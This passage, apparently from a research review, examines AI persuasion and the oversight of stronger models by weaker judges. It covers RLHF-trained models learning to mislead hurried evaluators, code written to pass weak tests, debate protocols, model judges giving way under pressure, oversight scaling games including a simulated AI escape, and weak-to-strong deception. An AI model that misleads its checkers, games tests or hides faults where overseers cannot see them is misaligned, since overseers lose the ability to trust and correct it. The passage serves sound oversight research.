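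It would also have to ask patients for their views beforehand. Suppose half of them start at 60 out of 100 in favour of surgery and half at 40, and the model strengthens each patient's existing view, so that they finish at 80 and 20. Every patient has moved by 20 points, but the average is still 50. Comparing each person's two ratings reveals these shifts. Earlier ratings also make the estimates more precise and, where random assignment is impossible, allow at least a rough comparison between people who started with similar views.

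Detecting small effects requires large samples. If shifts varied as widely as they did in PUPPET, a study would need about 840 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, and about 7,600 for a one-point difference. A developer with millions of users can reach those numbers more easily than a hospital can. If the measurements come from real patients, the model has already influenced them by the time anyone sees the result.

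Telling fair persuasion from manipulation is harder. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy because it counts both. They suggest the finance conversations may have worked so well partly because discussion helped people engage with the technical details. If so, some of the 27 learned something and changed their minds for good reasons.

One way to judge an AI's influence is to compare it with what people conclude after a fair hearing of the issue. Shen and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, with 4,088 Americans and 65 policy proposals, which compared the influence of language models with the results of deliberative polls. In these polls, people study balanced material and discuss it before giving their opinion. The models moved opinion in broadly the same direction as the polls. This is reassuring about those models, but it is little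 evidence about a model with a hidden goal, and a manipulator could still push people in the right direction by unfair means.

A hospital could also test the model on volunteers with imaginary cases, having it favour surgery in a random half of the conversations and the milder treatment in the other half, with the same medical facts in both. If most volunteers ended up preferring whichever treatment the model favoured, their decisions would be following its goal more than the facts. Honest argument could also persuade people either way when the two treatments are about equally good, so the test works best on cases where doctors agree that one is clearly better.

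## Weaker judges facing one persuasive adviser or two opposed ones

When a question has a right answer, researchers can count how often a persuasive model convinces a judge to choose a wrong one. Two experiments from 2024 did this with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, by reducing each question's options to the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. In one experiment, people became worse at judging a small model's answers after it learned to win their approval. In the other, judges were more accurate when the models were better at winning approval, because each model had an opponent. The models in both experiments are long out of date, but later work has built on the comparison.

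### Training a model to win approval

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and training then makes the first model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how this training affects the people who check the answers.

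Researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model, to answer questions about a passage and argue for its answers. They trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on chatbot users' general preferences. 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, saw the passage, the question and the model's argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and a correct verdict paid twice as much as a wrong one. In a parallel experiment, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by another small model was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

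A correct answer is the positive case here, so the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
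| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right. In the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. If evaluators had simply become more trusting, they would have accepted more right answers too. With the first QuALITY reward, errors rose more than approval, so evaluators probably also rejected more right answers than before. After training, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

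The model did not have to intend to mislead. Suppose it can only guess at the hard questions and is right half the time, however it argues. If it argues plainly, evaluators approve 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, or 55% overall. If it adds impressive statistics, they approve 80% and 65%, or 72.5% overall. Training favours the statistics because they raise the overall approval rate, which doesn't show that the whole gain came from wrong answers.

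Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding approval rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The original QuALITY model often argued badly for wrong answers. Some of its invented evidence was nonsense, and it could begin by defending one answer and finish by defending the other. After training, its invented evidence was more plausible and its arguments were more consistent. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which caused difficulty even for evaluators who looked them up.

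The programming task had too few human ratings to build a reward model. In a pilot, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the rise in errors.

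The time limit is the main reason for caution. The average passage has about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators had three. They had the source document but not enough time to read it properly, so the experiment is better evidence about hurried checking than about a gap in persuasive skill. Hurried checking is common, however. Wen and colleagues point out that developers often rely on feedback from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on each answer.

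A different objection applies to the programming reward, which was designed to imitate weak checking. But it matched people's verdicts almost as well as they matched each other's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, so these results do not show whether better persuaders would have made fewer mistakes.

### One adviser or two debaters

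Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, studied judges who had enough time but no passage. Models that had read a science-fiction story advised judges who had to answer questions about it without seeing it. They compared two set-ups:

- In consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge or a stand-in can question it.
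- In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and the judge then picks one.

A transcript could contain at most 900 words in either set-up, so the second debater did not give the judge more to read. Software marked a model's quotation from the story as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
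|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | 89% or more | 92.5% |

The human comparison used only 47 questions, but debate also beat consultancy for every model judge on a larger set of 400.

Khan and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between an uninformed judge and a fully informed one each method closes:

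gap closed = (accuracy with advice − accuracy without advice) ÷ (accuracy with the text − accuracy without advice)

For the model judges, debate closed a little over 60% of the gap and a single adviser closed about 13%. For human judges, debate closed 97% of the gap assuming people with the story would get 89% of the answers right, or 70% assuming they would get them all right.

The researchers then varied how persuasive the advisers were. The most effective method was to have a model write several versions of each argument and use the one that a second model rated as most convincing. A more persuasive single adviser made judges less accurate, because with one adviser:

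accuracy = ½ × (share persuaded by a right adviser + share not persuaded by a wrong one)

If an adviser argues for the right answer half the time and always persuades the judge, the judge is right exactly half the time. Judges became less accurate as advisers became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers, so they had more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

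In debates, more persuasive models made the judge more accurate. Only one debater can persuade the judge, and the extra skill helped the one with the right answer more than its opponent. This held for judges whose preferences were not used to select the arguments.

The judge's own ability also mattered more in debate. GPT-4 Turbo was a more accurate judge than Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at every level of debater skill. In consultancy, stronger judges were hardly more accurate than weaker ones, since understanding the adviser's case better is little help to a judge who hears only that case.

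Khan and colleagues selected arguments for approval, much as Wen and colleagues did. But a debater could also win approval by exposing its opponent's mistakes, so a debater could lose because of an error that the judge would have missed alone. It is unclear whether this check would still work after long training. Choosing the best of 16 arguments selects for approval less strongly than reinforcement learning does, and developers had trained all the models to be fairly honest. Khan and colleagues say that debate might not work with models that set out to deceive.

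### What the quotations do

Suppose a judge must decide whether a captain turned his ship back because he ran out of fuel or because the crew mutinied. A lone adviser argues for mutiny and quotes a real line in which a sailor grumbles about the food. To catch the error, the judge would have to think of asking what the captain said when he gave the order. In a debate, an opposing adviser quotes the captain reading the fuel gauge. The judge then only has to see which quotation bears more directly on the question, which takes much less skill than finding the captain's line.

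The judges' mistakes fit this account. After consultancy, human judges erred mostly because they had failed to get the crucial quotations out of an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. After a debate, they usually erred because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often by picking poor quotations. Letting human judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate, so the opposing debater seems to have brought out the evidence that skilful questioning brings out in consultancy.

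Khan and colleagues also varied what the advisers could use. GPT-4 Turbo judged most accurately when it saw only quotations, less accurately with both quotations and arguments, and least accurately with only arguments. The arguments, where rhetorical skill could matter most, helped the side with the wrong answer. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater can make up a different story, and a judge who has never seen the real one can't tell. Having an opponent is not always enough, since in earlier experiments one or two rounds of debate did not help people with hard reading questions.

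Debate also made the remaining errors easier to manage. Human judges who read a finished debate were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. This implies they were right on about 77% of the rest, so an overseer could set aside the less confident verdicts for a closer look. Taking a majority vote over three verdicts from the same model removed 19% of its errors in debate but made the model slightly less accurate in consultancy. Voting cancels random errors, but a lone adviser tends to push the judge in the same direction every time.

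Source documents also seem to matter for recognising manipulation. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports preliminary tests of model judges on questions with a right answer. The judges were generally good at recognising manipulative advice, but failed when they could not see the source material.

The patient's case is easier to judge than a question about a story in one respect. A rival model with access to the medical literature could tell the nurse that the first model mentioned the milder treatment only once, in an unrelated sentence, and she could confirm this in seconds. A list of tactics misses that kind of omission. The case is harder in another respect, because the nurse needs to know whether the model argued fairly, and Khan and colleagues asked judges only which answer was right. If the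 patient did need the operation, a model that frightened him into it would have been on the winning side of such a debate, so the nurse would have to make the fairness of the advice the subject of the debate.

These results don't settle the equal-skill claim, because the researchers put judges at a disadvantage by withholding the story, not by limiting their persuasive skill. In many trials, GPT-4 Turbo judged copies of itself, so the judge and debaters were equally good at arguing. Nobody measured how persuasive the human judges were. The better evidence comes from less capable models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also judged more accurately with two GPT-4 Turbo debaters than with one GPT-4 Turbo adviser.

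### Flaws that nobody can point to

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on more kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and logic, with judges that were weaker models than the debaters. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer on every task. But debate reliably improved on the judge answering alone only where the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, and results on the other tasks were mixed. More capable debaters improved judges' accuracy, but by less than Khan and colleagues had found.

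The difference makes sense if debate works mainly by showing the judge evidence that was hidden from her. In a mathematics problem, she can already see everything relevant but lacks the ability to follow the reasoning, which a quotation can't give her.

Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater gives a long argument whose flaw could be in any of many steps. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step, and the judge sees nothing wrong with whichever step she examines. Suppose an argument has 200 independent steps, each 99.5% likely to be right. Every step looks safe, but the chance that they are all right is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is either, in which case cross-examination won't reveal it. A judge who rejected all long arguments would avoid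 this problem but would also reject many sound ones.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, offers one theoretical reply, in which one model breaks its claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The first model then has to challenge particular estimates. A model that has produced a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw lies gains little from this, because it can't tell which estimates to challenge. The honest side can then win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, without having to search the whole argument.

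The proof assumes that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The 200-step argument breaks that assumption. If each step were 99.9% likely to be right instead of 99.5%, the chance that all of them are right would rise from 37% to 82%, and hardly anyone can estimate probabilities that precisely. The proof also doesn't show that real models would learn the honest strategy or that human judges would follow the debate.

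The problem is worst for long technical arguments, such as a case that a new AI system is safe. It is less severe for advice to a patient, which usually depends on a few facts that a rival adviser could check one by one.

### Claims on which people already have views

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people feel more strongly about than the obscure science-fiction stories in the QuALITY experiments. They used 121 claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical ones. Experts had labelled the claims after checking them against journal articles. Of the 68 human judges, half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. GPT-4o, a newer model than those in the QuALITY experiments, was both adviser and debater, and argued from references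 it could cite.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with a single adviser it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's lead over a single adviser was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views but 4.7 points for sceptics, which could be due to chance. The improvement from debate was much smaller than the 28 points that human judges gained from debate about stories, perhaps because people gave up their existing opinions less readily.

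Judges did not always agree with the single adviser at the start. The next table, calculated from the published results, shows how often their final answer matched the adviser's.

| Adviser's answer | Judge agreed at first | Judge disagreed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong | 81% | 51% |

When the adviser was wrong, it persuaded about half of the judges who started with the right answer to abandon it. Judges ended up with the adviser's answer in about 84% of sessions when it was right, but also in about 63% when it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.67, which is better than people do at detecting lies face to face.

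The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between how sure people are and whether they turn out to be right. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate but 0.335 after hearing one adviser, so in the second case they would have done better by always saying "50%".

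The same experiment used models as judges. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was right 70.7% of the time after hearing two GPT-4o debaters, about the same as GPT-4o itself (69.8%). With a single adviser, Qwen's accuracy was 19 points lower, barely better than chance. The opposing debater seems to have made up for a large gap in general ability. If persuasive skill rises with general ability, this is evidence against the strong form of the equal-skill claim. The evidence is limited because 70% accuracy is far from reliable and both models may have known many of the answers from their training data.

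The researchers also gave GPT-4o judges personas that matched the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Tailoring arguments to the judges did not visibly reduce their accuracy, presumably because both debaters could do it, whereas a lone adviser would have no opponent to cancel the effect.

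Two language models classified the debaters' arguments. By their classification, debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely appealed to emotion or tried to build rapport. The experiment therefore tested how well judges handle one-sided evidence more than how well they handle manipulation.

### Advocates of unequal skill

Khan and colleagues measured their judges' accuracy with copies of the same model arguing both sides. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, examined what happens when one side has the better advocate, as is often the case in court. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the original judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups decided who should win after reading one argument from each side, always written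 by two different models.

The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. A judge who ignored the quality of the arguments would have ruled for each advocate about half the time, because each was equally likely to argue for either party. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time. The large commercial models were among the judges least swayed by the stronger advocate.

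These cases have no agreed right answer, so the results can't show how often skilled advocates led judges to the wrong one. Some of the better advocates may have won by noticing a good legal point that the others missed, which is what a court would want. A judge that seems hard to sway may be guessing, or favouring whichever side it reads first.

An opponent protects the judge only if it argues well enough. Suppose that when two debaters are equally skilled, the one arguing for the truth has 3 to 1 odds of winning, so the judge is right 75% of the time. If the debater arguing for the wrong answer is skilled enough to win four out of five evenly balanced cases, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the two advantages multiply, the judge's odds of being right fall to 3 to 4, or 43%. A hospital that used a small, cheap model to argue against a leading one could therefore do worse than with no debate.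 Using a second copy of the leading model would solve this, though it might have the same blind spots as the first.

The nurse doesn't need to argue well in this arrangement, because the two models do the arguing. Her assistant needs skill comparable to the opposing model's instead, and a developer can improve an assistant's skill much more easily than a person's.

### Judges that give way under pressure

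Developers increasingly use models as judges, because people can't read everything that models write. Such a judge may also face the model whose work it has judged, for example if that model can appeal. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested how firmly nine leading models held to their verdicts. The tasks included deciding whether a reply was unsafe or toxic and whether a person or an AI had written a text.

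Asking a judge again, adding irrelevant characters to the prompt, or swapping the order of two arguments changed only 2% to 9% of its verdicts on average. When a user falsely claimed over ten turns that three independent reviewers disagreed, judges changed between 19% and 71% of their verdicts, depending on the task. When another model argued against the verdict and adapted to the judge's replies, they changed between 62% and 91%. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts when asked again, but was among the easier judges to sway under sustained pressure.

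Most changes of verdict were for the worse. With the adaptive persuader, 70% of changes moved away from the correct label, so every ten changes left the judge with about four fewer correct verdicts. This could happen even if the judges had no preference for bad arguments and simply gave way without regard to the truth, which would still be a problem in an overseer. If a judge starts out right on 70% of cases and pressure works equally well on right and wrong verdicts, 70% of the changes will be for the worse.

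In some trials, the judge and the persuader were copies of the same model, so they had the same persuasive skill and the results bear directly on the equal-skill claim. Claude Opus 4.6 gave way to its copy 70% of the time and GPT-5.4 69% of the time, while the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 did so only 19% of the time. Some of these changes were corrections, so the rates overstate how often a copy misled the judge. Still, equal skill did not make Claude or GPT-5.4 steady, and Grok's lower rate can't be explained by an advantage in persuasive skill over its opponent.

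In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini compare pairs of chatbot replies to 100 prompts. Both models' verdicts were stable when they were asked again, but they reversed 49% of their verdicts when someone argued for the reply they had rejected. Of these reversals, 64% were harmful. Claiming that experts disagreed worked better than giving reasons. The judges stayed highly confident even in verdicts that were easy to overturn.

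In a second test, the challenge favoured one of the replies regardless of which the judge had chosen. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they did not move towards the favoured reply any more than they did after a neutral request to reconsider. Judges that weighed the arguments would have moved towards the favoured reply, so these judges seem to have treated any challenge as a sign that they had made a mistake. If so, a persuader needs very little skill to make them change their verdicts, but it may have trouble steering them towards a particular answer when there are more than two.

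Both studies have limits. *Jagged Judges* deliberately used borderline cases, and milder kinds of pressure changed fewer verdicts in an ordinary sample from one of the datasets. The adaptive persuader was about as effective on that sample (70.3%) as on the borderline cases (69.7%). Neither study shows how people would have done under the same pressure. Rahman and colleagues' judges abandoned the right answer about half the time when a wrong adviser opposed them, which suggests that people might not do much better.

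In all these trials, the judge heard from one side and had to keep talking to it. The nurse put herself in the same position when she took her doubts to the model. An overseer can avoid it by recording the verdict before the model can reply and reopening it only for new evidence that someone can check. *Jagged Judges* also describes a way to find the weakest verdicts in advance. The more the nine models agreed about a case before any pressure, the less likely each was to change its verdict later (an average correlation of about −0.59). A hospital could have several models judge each transcript separately and send the nurse any transcripts they disagree about.

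## Games that measure how far an overseer can lag behind

Experiments with weaker judges usually compare a handful of models and show which of them did better, but not how much weaker an overseer can be and still succeed. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this gap in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having language models of different ability play games against each other. In each game, one player tries to do something it shouldn't, and the other, the overseer, tries to stop it.

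### A separate rating for each role

The researchers used Elo scores, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. Every model played both roles and received two ratings in each game, one for deceiving and one for detecting. The overseer's chance of winning is:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D ÷ 400))

Here D is the opponent's deceiving rating minus the overseer's detecting rating. If the overseer is 400 points behind, D ÷ 400 is 1, so its chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 1 in 11. It wins about 24% of games when it is 200 points behind and half when the ratings are equal.

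The overseer's chances therefore fall gradually as the gap grows. But an overseer with the same rating as its opponent is still far from reliable. To win 90% of games, the overseer must be rated about 382 points higher than its opponent, and to win 99%, about 798 points higher.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. A gap in general ability need not produce an equal gap in a game. Suppose that 100 points of general ability add only 50 points to each side's skill in the game, and that models of equal ability are evenly matched. An overseer 400 points behind in general ability is then only 200 points behind in the game, and wins 24% of the time instead of 9%. If the rules also favour the overseer by 200 points, it wins half its games.

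Engels and colleagues describe the relation between general ability and skill at a game as a straight line with a plateau at each end. Below some minimum, extra ability makes no difference, just as a slightly brighter toddler still loses every game of chess. Between that minimum and some maximum, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed amount to the player's rating at the game. Above the maximum, extra ability again makes no difference, just as two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw even if one has more general ability.

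They checked this on a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The winning strategy is to reach 1, 6, 11 and 16, because the opponent can't stop a player on one of these numbers from reaching the next. The models wrote programs to play the game. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose among stronger ones, and levelled off among those that had found the strategy, though some of the weaker models fit this pattern poorly.

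### If one skill rises faster than the other

How far an overseer can safely lag depends on the slopes of the two lines. The next table covers a hypothetical case where the two skills are equal at a general ability of 1,200 and the opponent's general ability is always 400 points above the overseer's.

| General ability of overseer and opponent | Overseer's wins if detecting rises 1 point per point of ability and deceiving rises ½ | Overseer's wins if detecting rises ½ and deceiving rises 1 |
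|---|---|---|
| 1,200 and 1,600 | 24% | 9% |
| 1,600 and 2,000 | 50% | 3% |
| 2,000 and 2,400 | 76% | 1% |

As both sides become more capable, a gap between them that was dangerous at first becomes tolerable if detecting skill rises faster than deceiving skill, and hopeless if it rises more slowly. This can change once either skill plateaus. An overseer may eventually catch up with an opponent that has stopped getting better at deceiving, but it gains nothing from becoming more capable once its own detecting skill has levelled off.

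In this version of the party game Mafia, one player is secretly the mafia and the other five are villagers, who act as the overseer. The mafia eliminates a villager each night. Each day, the surviving players talk, then vote to eliminate someone they suspect. The villagers win by voting out the mafia, and the mafia wins when only one villager is left. Ratings for detecting and deceiving both rose roughly in a straight line with general ability, but detecting rose faster, which is encouraging.

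In Debate, the overseer is the judge, who reads three rounds of argument without seeing any source text behind the question. Judges' ratings rose with general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected this because the debaters work against each other, which is also why persuasive debaters did not harm the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments. The result held on three of the four question sets, and neither rating changed much on the fourth. Each set had only 20 questions.

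### Closing the gap in steps

An overseer facing a much stronger model could use models of intermediate ability, starting by overseeing one slightly stronger than itself. If that succeeds, people trust that model and use it to oversee a third, and so on up to the strongest. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The whole process fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

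Adding steps can lower the chance of success. Suppose that both slopes are 1, neither side has an advantage when the models are equally able, and the total gap is 400 points. A single step succeeds 9.1% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 5.8% of the time, and four steps all succeed only 1.7% of the time. But if the game gives the overseer an 800-point advantage and the total gap is 800, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, while five steps all succeed 88% of the time. The scheme only helps in games where the overseer has the advantage over an equally able model, or gains it as the models improve.

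Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 points below the target in general ability, using the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps for each game. The estimates were 13.5% for Mafia, 51.7% for Debate, 10.0% for Backdoor Code (a game about hidden flaws in programs) and 9.4% for Wargames (a simulated escape by an AI). They are lower still for stronger targets. For comparison, the researchers cite American standards that require aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour.

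No game had a gap of 400 points, though. The models' Arena ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a difference of 274, so the estimates depend on the straight lines continuing beyond the data. All the models are also at least a year and a half old.

The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In Mafia, villagers who drew lots each day would have a 1/6 chance of eliminating the mafia on the first day and, if that failed, a 1/4 chance on the second. They would win at least 37.5% of games however well the mafia played, although Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win the games other than Debate. If villagers won only 13.5%, the discussion would be making their votes worse than chance. It's also possible that the line doesn't extend that far, since the villagers' results should level off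 somewhere and the estimates assume that they don't.

The nested scheme also assumes that its steps are independent, which is false if the models share a blind spot. It further assumes that a model that fails to evade its overseer in one game is fit to oversee the next.

### Whether one model deceives better than it detects

A model's two ratings can't show by themselves whether it deceives better than it detects, because when copies of one model play each other, the result depends partly on the rules. For example, adding two villagers to a game of Mafia changes how often the mafia wins, even though the model is the same. To learn about the model itself, researchers have to compare how fast the two skills improve, or compare the model with people.

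*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that skill at deceiving grows faster than skill at detecting deception. It reports 100 games of Werewolf, a relative of Mafia, with two werewolves among eight players. One of the other players could learn someone's role each night, and another could protect someone from attack. After every statement, the speaker privately labelled it honest or deceptive, and the other players judged which it was. The werewolves won 70 games and the villagers 10, while 20 had no winner.

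The werewolves would win about 77% of games even if the two special roles did nothing and the players exiled someone at random each day. So the result mostly shows that the villagers got little out of talking, and isn't clear evidence that deception worked.

The judgments of individual statements support this. *WOLF* reports that 71% to 73% of accusations were correct, but speakers had labelled about 72% of the judged statements deceptive, so a player who flagged every statement would have done as well. According to the published counts, players flagged 57% of deceptive statements and 44% of honest ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.33, slightly above the 0.24 for people who judged liars face to face in the first DeceIT experiment.

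However, the labels are a problem. Villagers labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive, almost as many as the werewolves (76%), apparently because the label covered hedging and holding things back. But the abstract gives the werewolves' rate as 31%. *WOLF* also claims that fabrications were easier to catch than omissions, but in its table players flagged 40% of fabrications, 58% of omissions and 51% of honest statements. Given these inconsistencies, *WOLF* is some evidence that the models detected deception badly, but not that they were better at producing it.

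*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared GPT-4o with people at the game Mafia, using 35 games that GPT-4o played against copies of itself and 28 games played by people. GPT-4 Turbo read the transcripts, with the players' roles removed, and picked two players as the likely mafia. It identified at least one mafia member in 52.27% of the transcripts from GPT-4o's games and 58.62% of those from human games. Random guessing would have done so in 38% and 40%, respectively.

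Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived better than people did. The difference is about 0.9 times its standard error, even if one treats transcripts cut from the same game as independent, so it could easily be luck. The order reversed on the fourth day of play, though few games lasted that long. The transcripts also differed greatly in length, averaging about 430 words for human games and 29,500 for GPT-4o games. The researchers reply that the detector did better when it saw more days of a game, so length did not overwhelm it. This is reasonable, but a model that writes about 70 times as much without giving more away is not doing the same thing as a human player. Nobody tested how well GPT-4o or the people detected each other's lies, so the comparison covers only deception, not detection.

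Newer work suggests that developers can train a model to detect deception without training it to deceive. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 250 games of Avalon, in which two of five players secretly sabotage the group's missions. Language models, including GPT-5.2, wrote the dialogue. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the reasoning of an honest player trying to identify the saboteurs. None of that reasoning took a saboteur's point of view or planned a deception.

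Before training, Qwen named exactly the right two players in 12 of 25 new games. After training, its best version did so in 18, the same as the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 and more than GPT-5.6 Sol (16) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (14). A random guess would be right one time in six. With only 25 games, these scores are weak evidence that one leading model is better than another, and Qwen's improvement could be partly luck.

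This is evidence against the strong form of the equal-skill claim, since a small model learned to catch lies written by much more capable ones without any practice at lying. It isn't conclusive, because nobody measured how well the trained Qwen could deceive, and the instructions deliberately made some saboteurs clumsy. Qwen may also have learned the habits of the models that wrote the dialogue. In 20 games between people, the same version named exactly the right pair in 7, up from 4 before training, and some other trained versions did no better than the untrained model. Saad and colleagues did not test any of them outside Avalon.

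The games by Engels and colleagues could provide a more direct test, because each model has separate ratings for deceiving and detecting. Researchers could compare models of similar general ability to see whether the better deceivers are also the better detectors. If general ability weren't held fixed, a correlation like the one in people would be unsurprising, because more capable models are better at both in Mafia.

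### Errors where the supervisor is ignorant

A weaker overseer may also shape a stronger model by training it. In earlier work, Collin Burns and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weak model's labels often becomes more accurate than the weak model. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked where the strong model makes its remaining mistakes. They worried that it would behave well on everything the weak model understood and badly on the rest, a pattern they call weak-to-strong deception.

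They trained a weak model on human judgments of which of two replies was less harmful. The weak model then labelled new examples, and a stronger model learned from those labels. In some versions, the stronger model also had a conflicting goal, such as preferring helpful replies, which are sometimes harmful. They compared this model with a version trained without the conflicting goal, and counted the questions that only the model with the conflicting goal got wrong.

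They sorted these new errors by what each model knew. A model counted as knowing an answer if a version of it trained on human labels gave the right answer at least 75% confidence. The deception score is:

deception score = new errors on questions that only the strong model knew ÷ all new errors

In the first set of experiments, scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the student became stronger or the teacher weaker. The models in the main experiments, from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, were small and already old at the time, but the pattern should worry a weak overseer, because the further she lags behind the model, the more of its new faults occur where she can't see them.

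Calling the score "deception" overstates what it measures. Suppose only the strong model knows the answers to 450 of 1,000 questions. If a conflicting goal causes 100 errors at random, about 45 will fall among those 450 questions, and the score will be about 0.45. A stronger student knows more that its teacher doesn't, so its score would rise even if its errors were random.

Yang and colleagues considered this and found that, with one of the teachers, the score grew faster than the share of questions that only the student knew. They concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive. But a simpler process could have the same effect. When the teacher is confident, its label might be 0.95, which pulls the student firmly towards that answer, whereas a label of 0.55 from an unsure teacher pulls so weakly that a second goal can easily outweigh it. The student's errors would then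 be concentrated on the questions where the teacher was least sure.

The pattern remained in later experiments, where the student saw only which reply the teacher preferred and not the probabilities. Unsure teachers also give more wrong and inconsistent labels, so this result doesn't rule out the simpler explanation. Training the student only on correct, confident labels didn't help either. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of some deeper mechanism by which students detect gaps in their teachers' knowledge. Another possible explanation is that removing the doubtful examples left nothing to counter the second goal in that area.

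The student's errors aren't deception in the ordinary sense, because the teacher finished its labels before the student's training began, so the student could not have misled it. A student that deceives deliberately might well get a high score, but so might one with no information that a teacher exists.

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that depends even less on intent. Its "blind-spot deception" is the share of the strong model's errors in which it is confidently wrong while the weak model is close to undecided. The strong model need not know the right answer, so unintended mistakes count. In tests with two datasets and four ways of training the two models, the best predictor of such errors was the variance of the strong model's scores (how widely they spread).

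Osooli and colleagues propose using this variance as an early warning. Part of the link between variance and confident errors may come from how those errors are defined, since a model can be confidently wrong only when its scores are far from 0.5, and widely spread scores make that more common. The variance could still be a useful warning, but it doesn't explain why the errors fall where the weak model is uncertain.

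Even without intent, the effect on oversight is serious, because a model trained on the nurse's verdicts may keep its faults in specialties she knows little about. The remedy is for specialists to review a random sample that includes the cases she was unsure about. Yang and colleagues also tried placing an intermediate model between teacher and student, similar to the nested scheme. This lowered the deception score, but a substantial problem remained.

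### From games to open-ended influence

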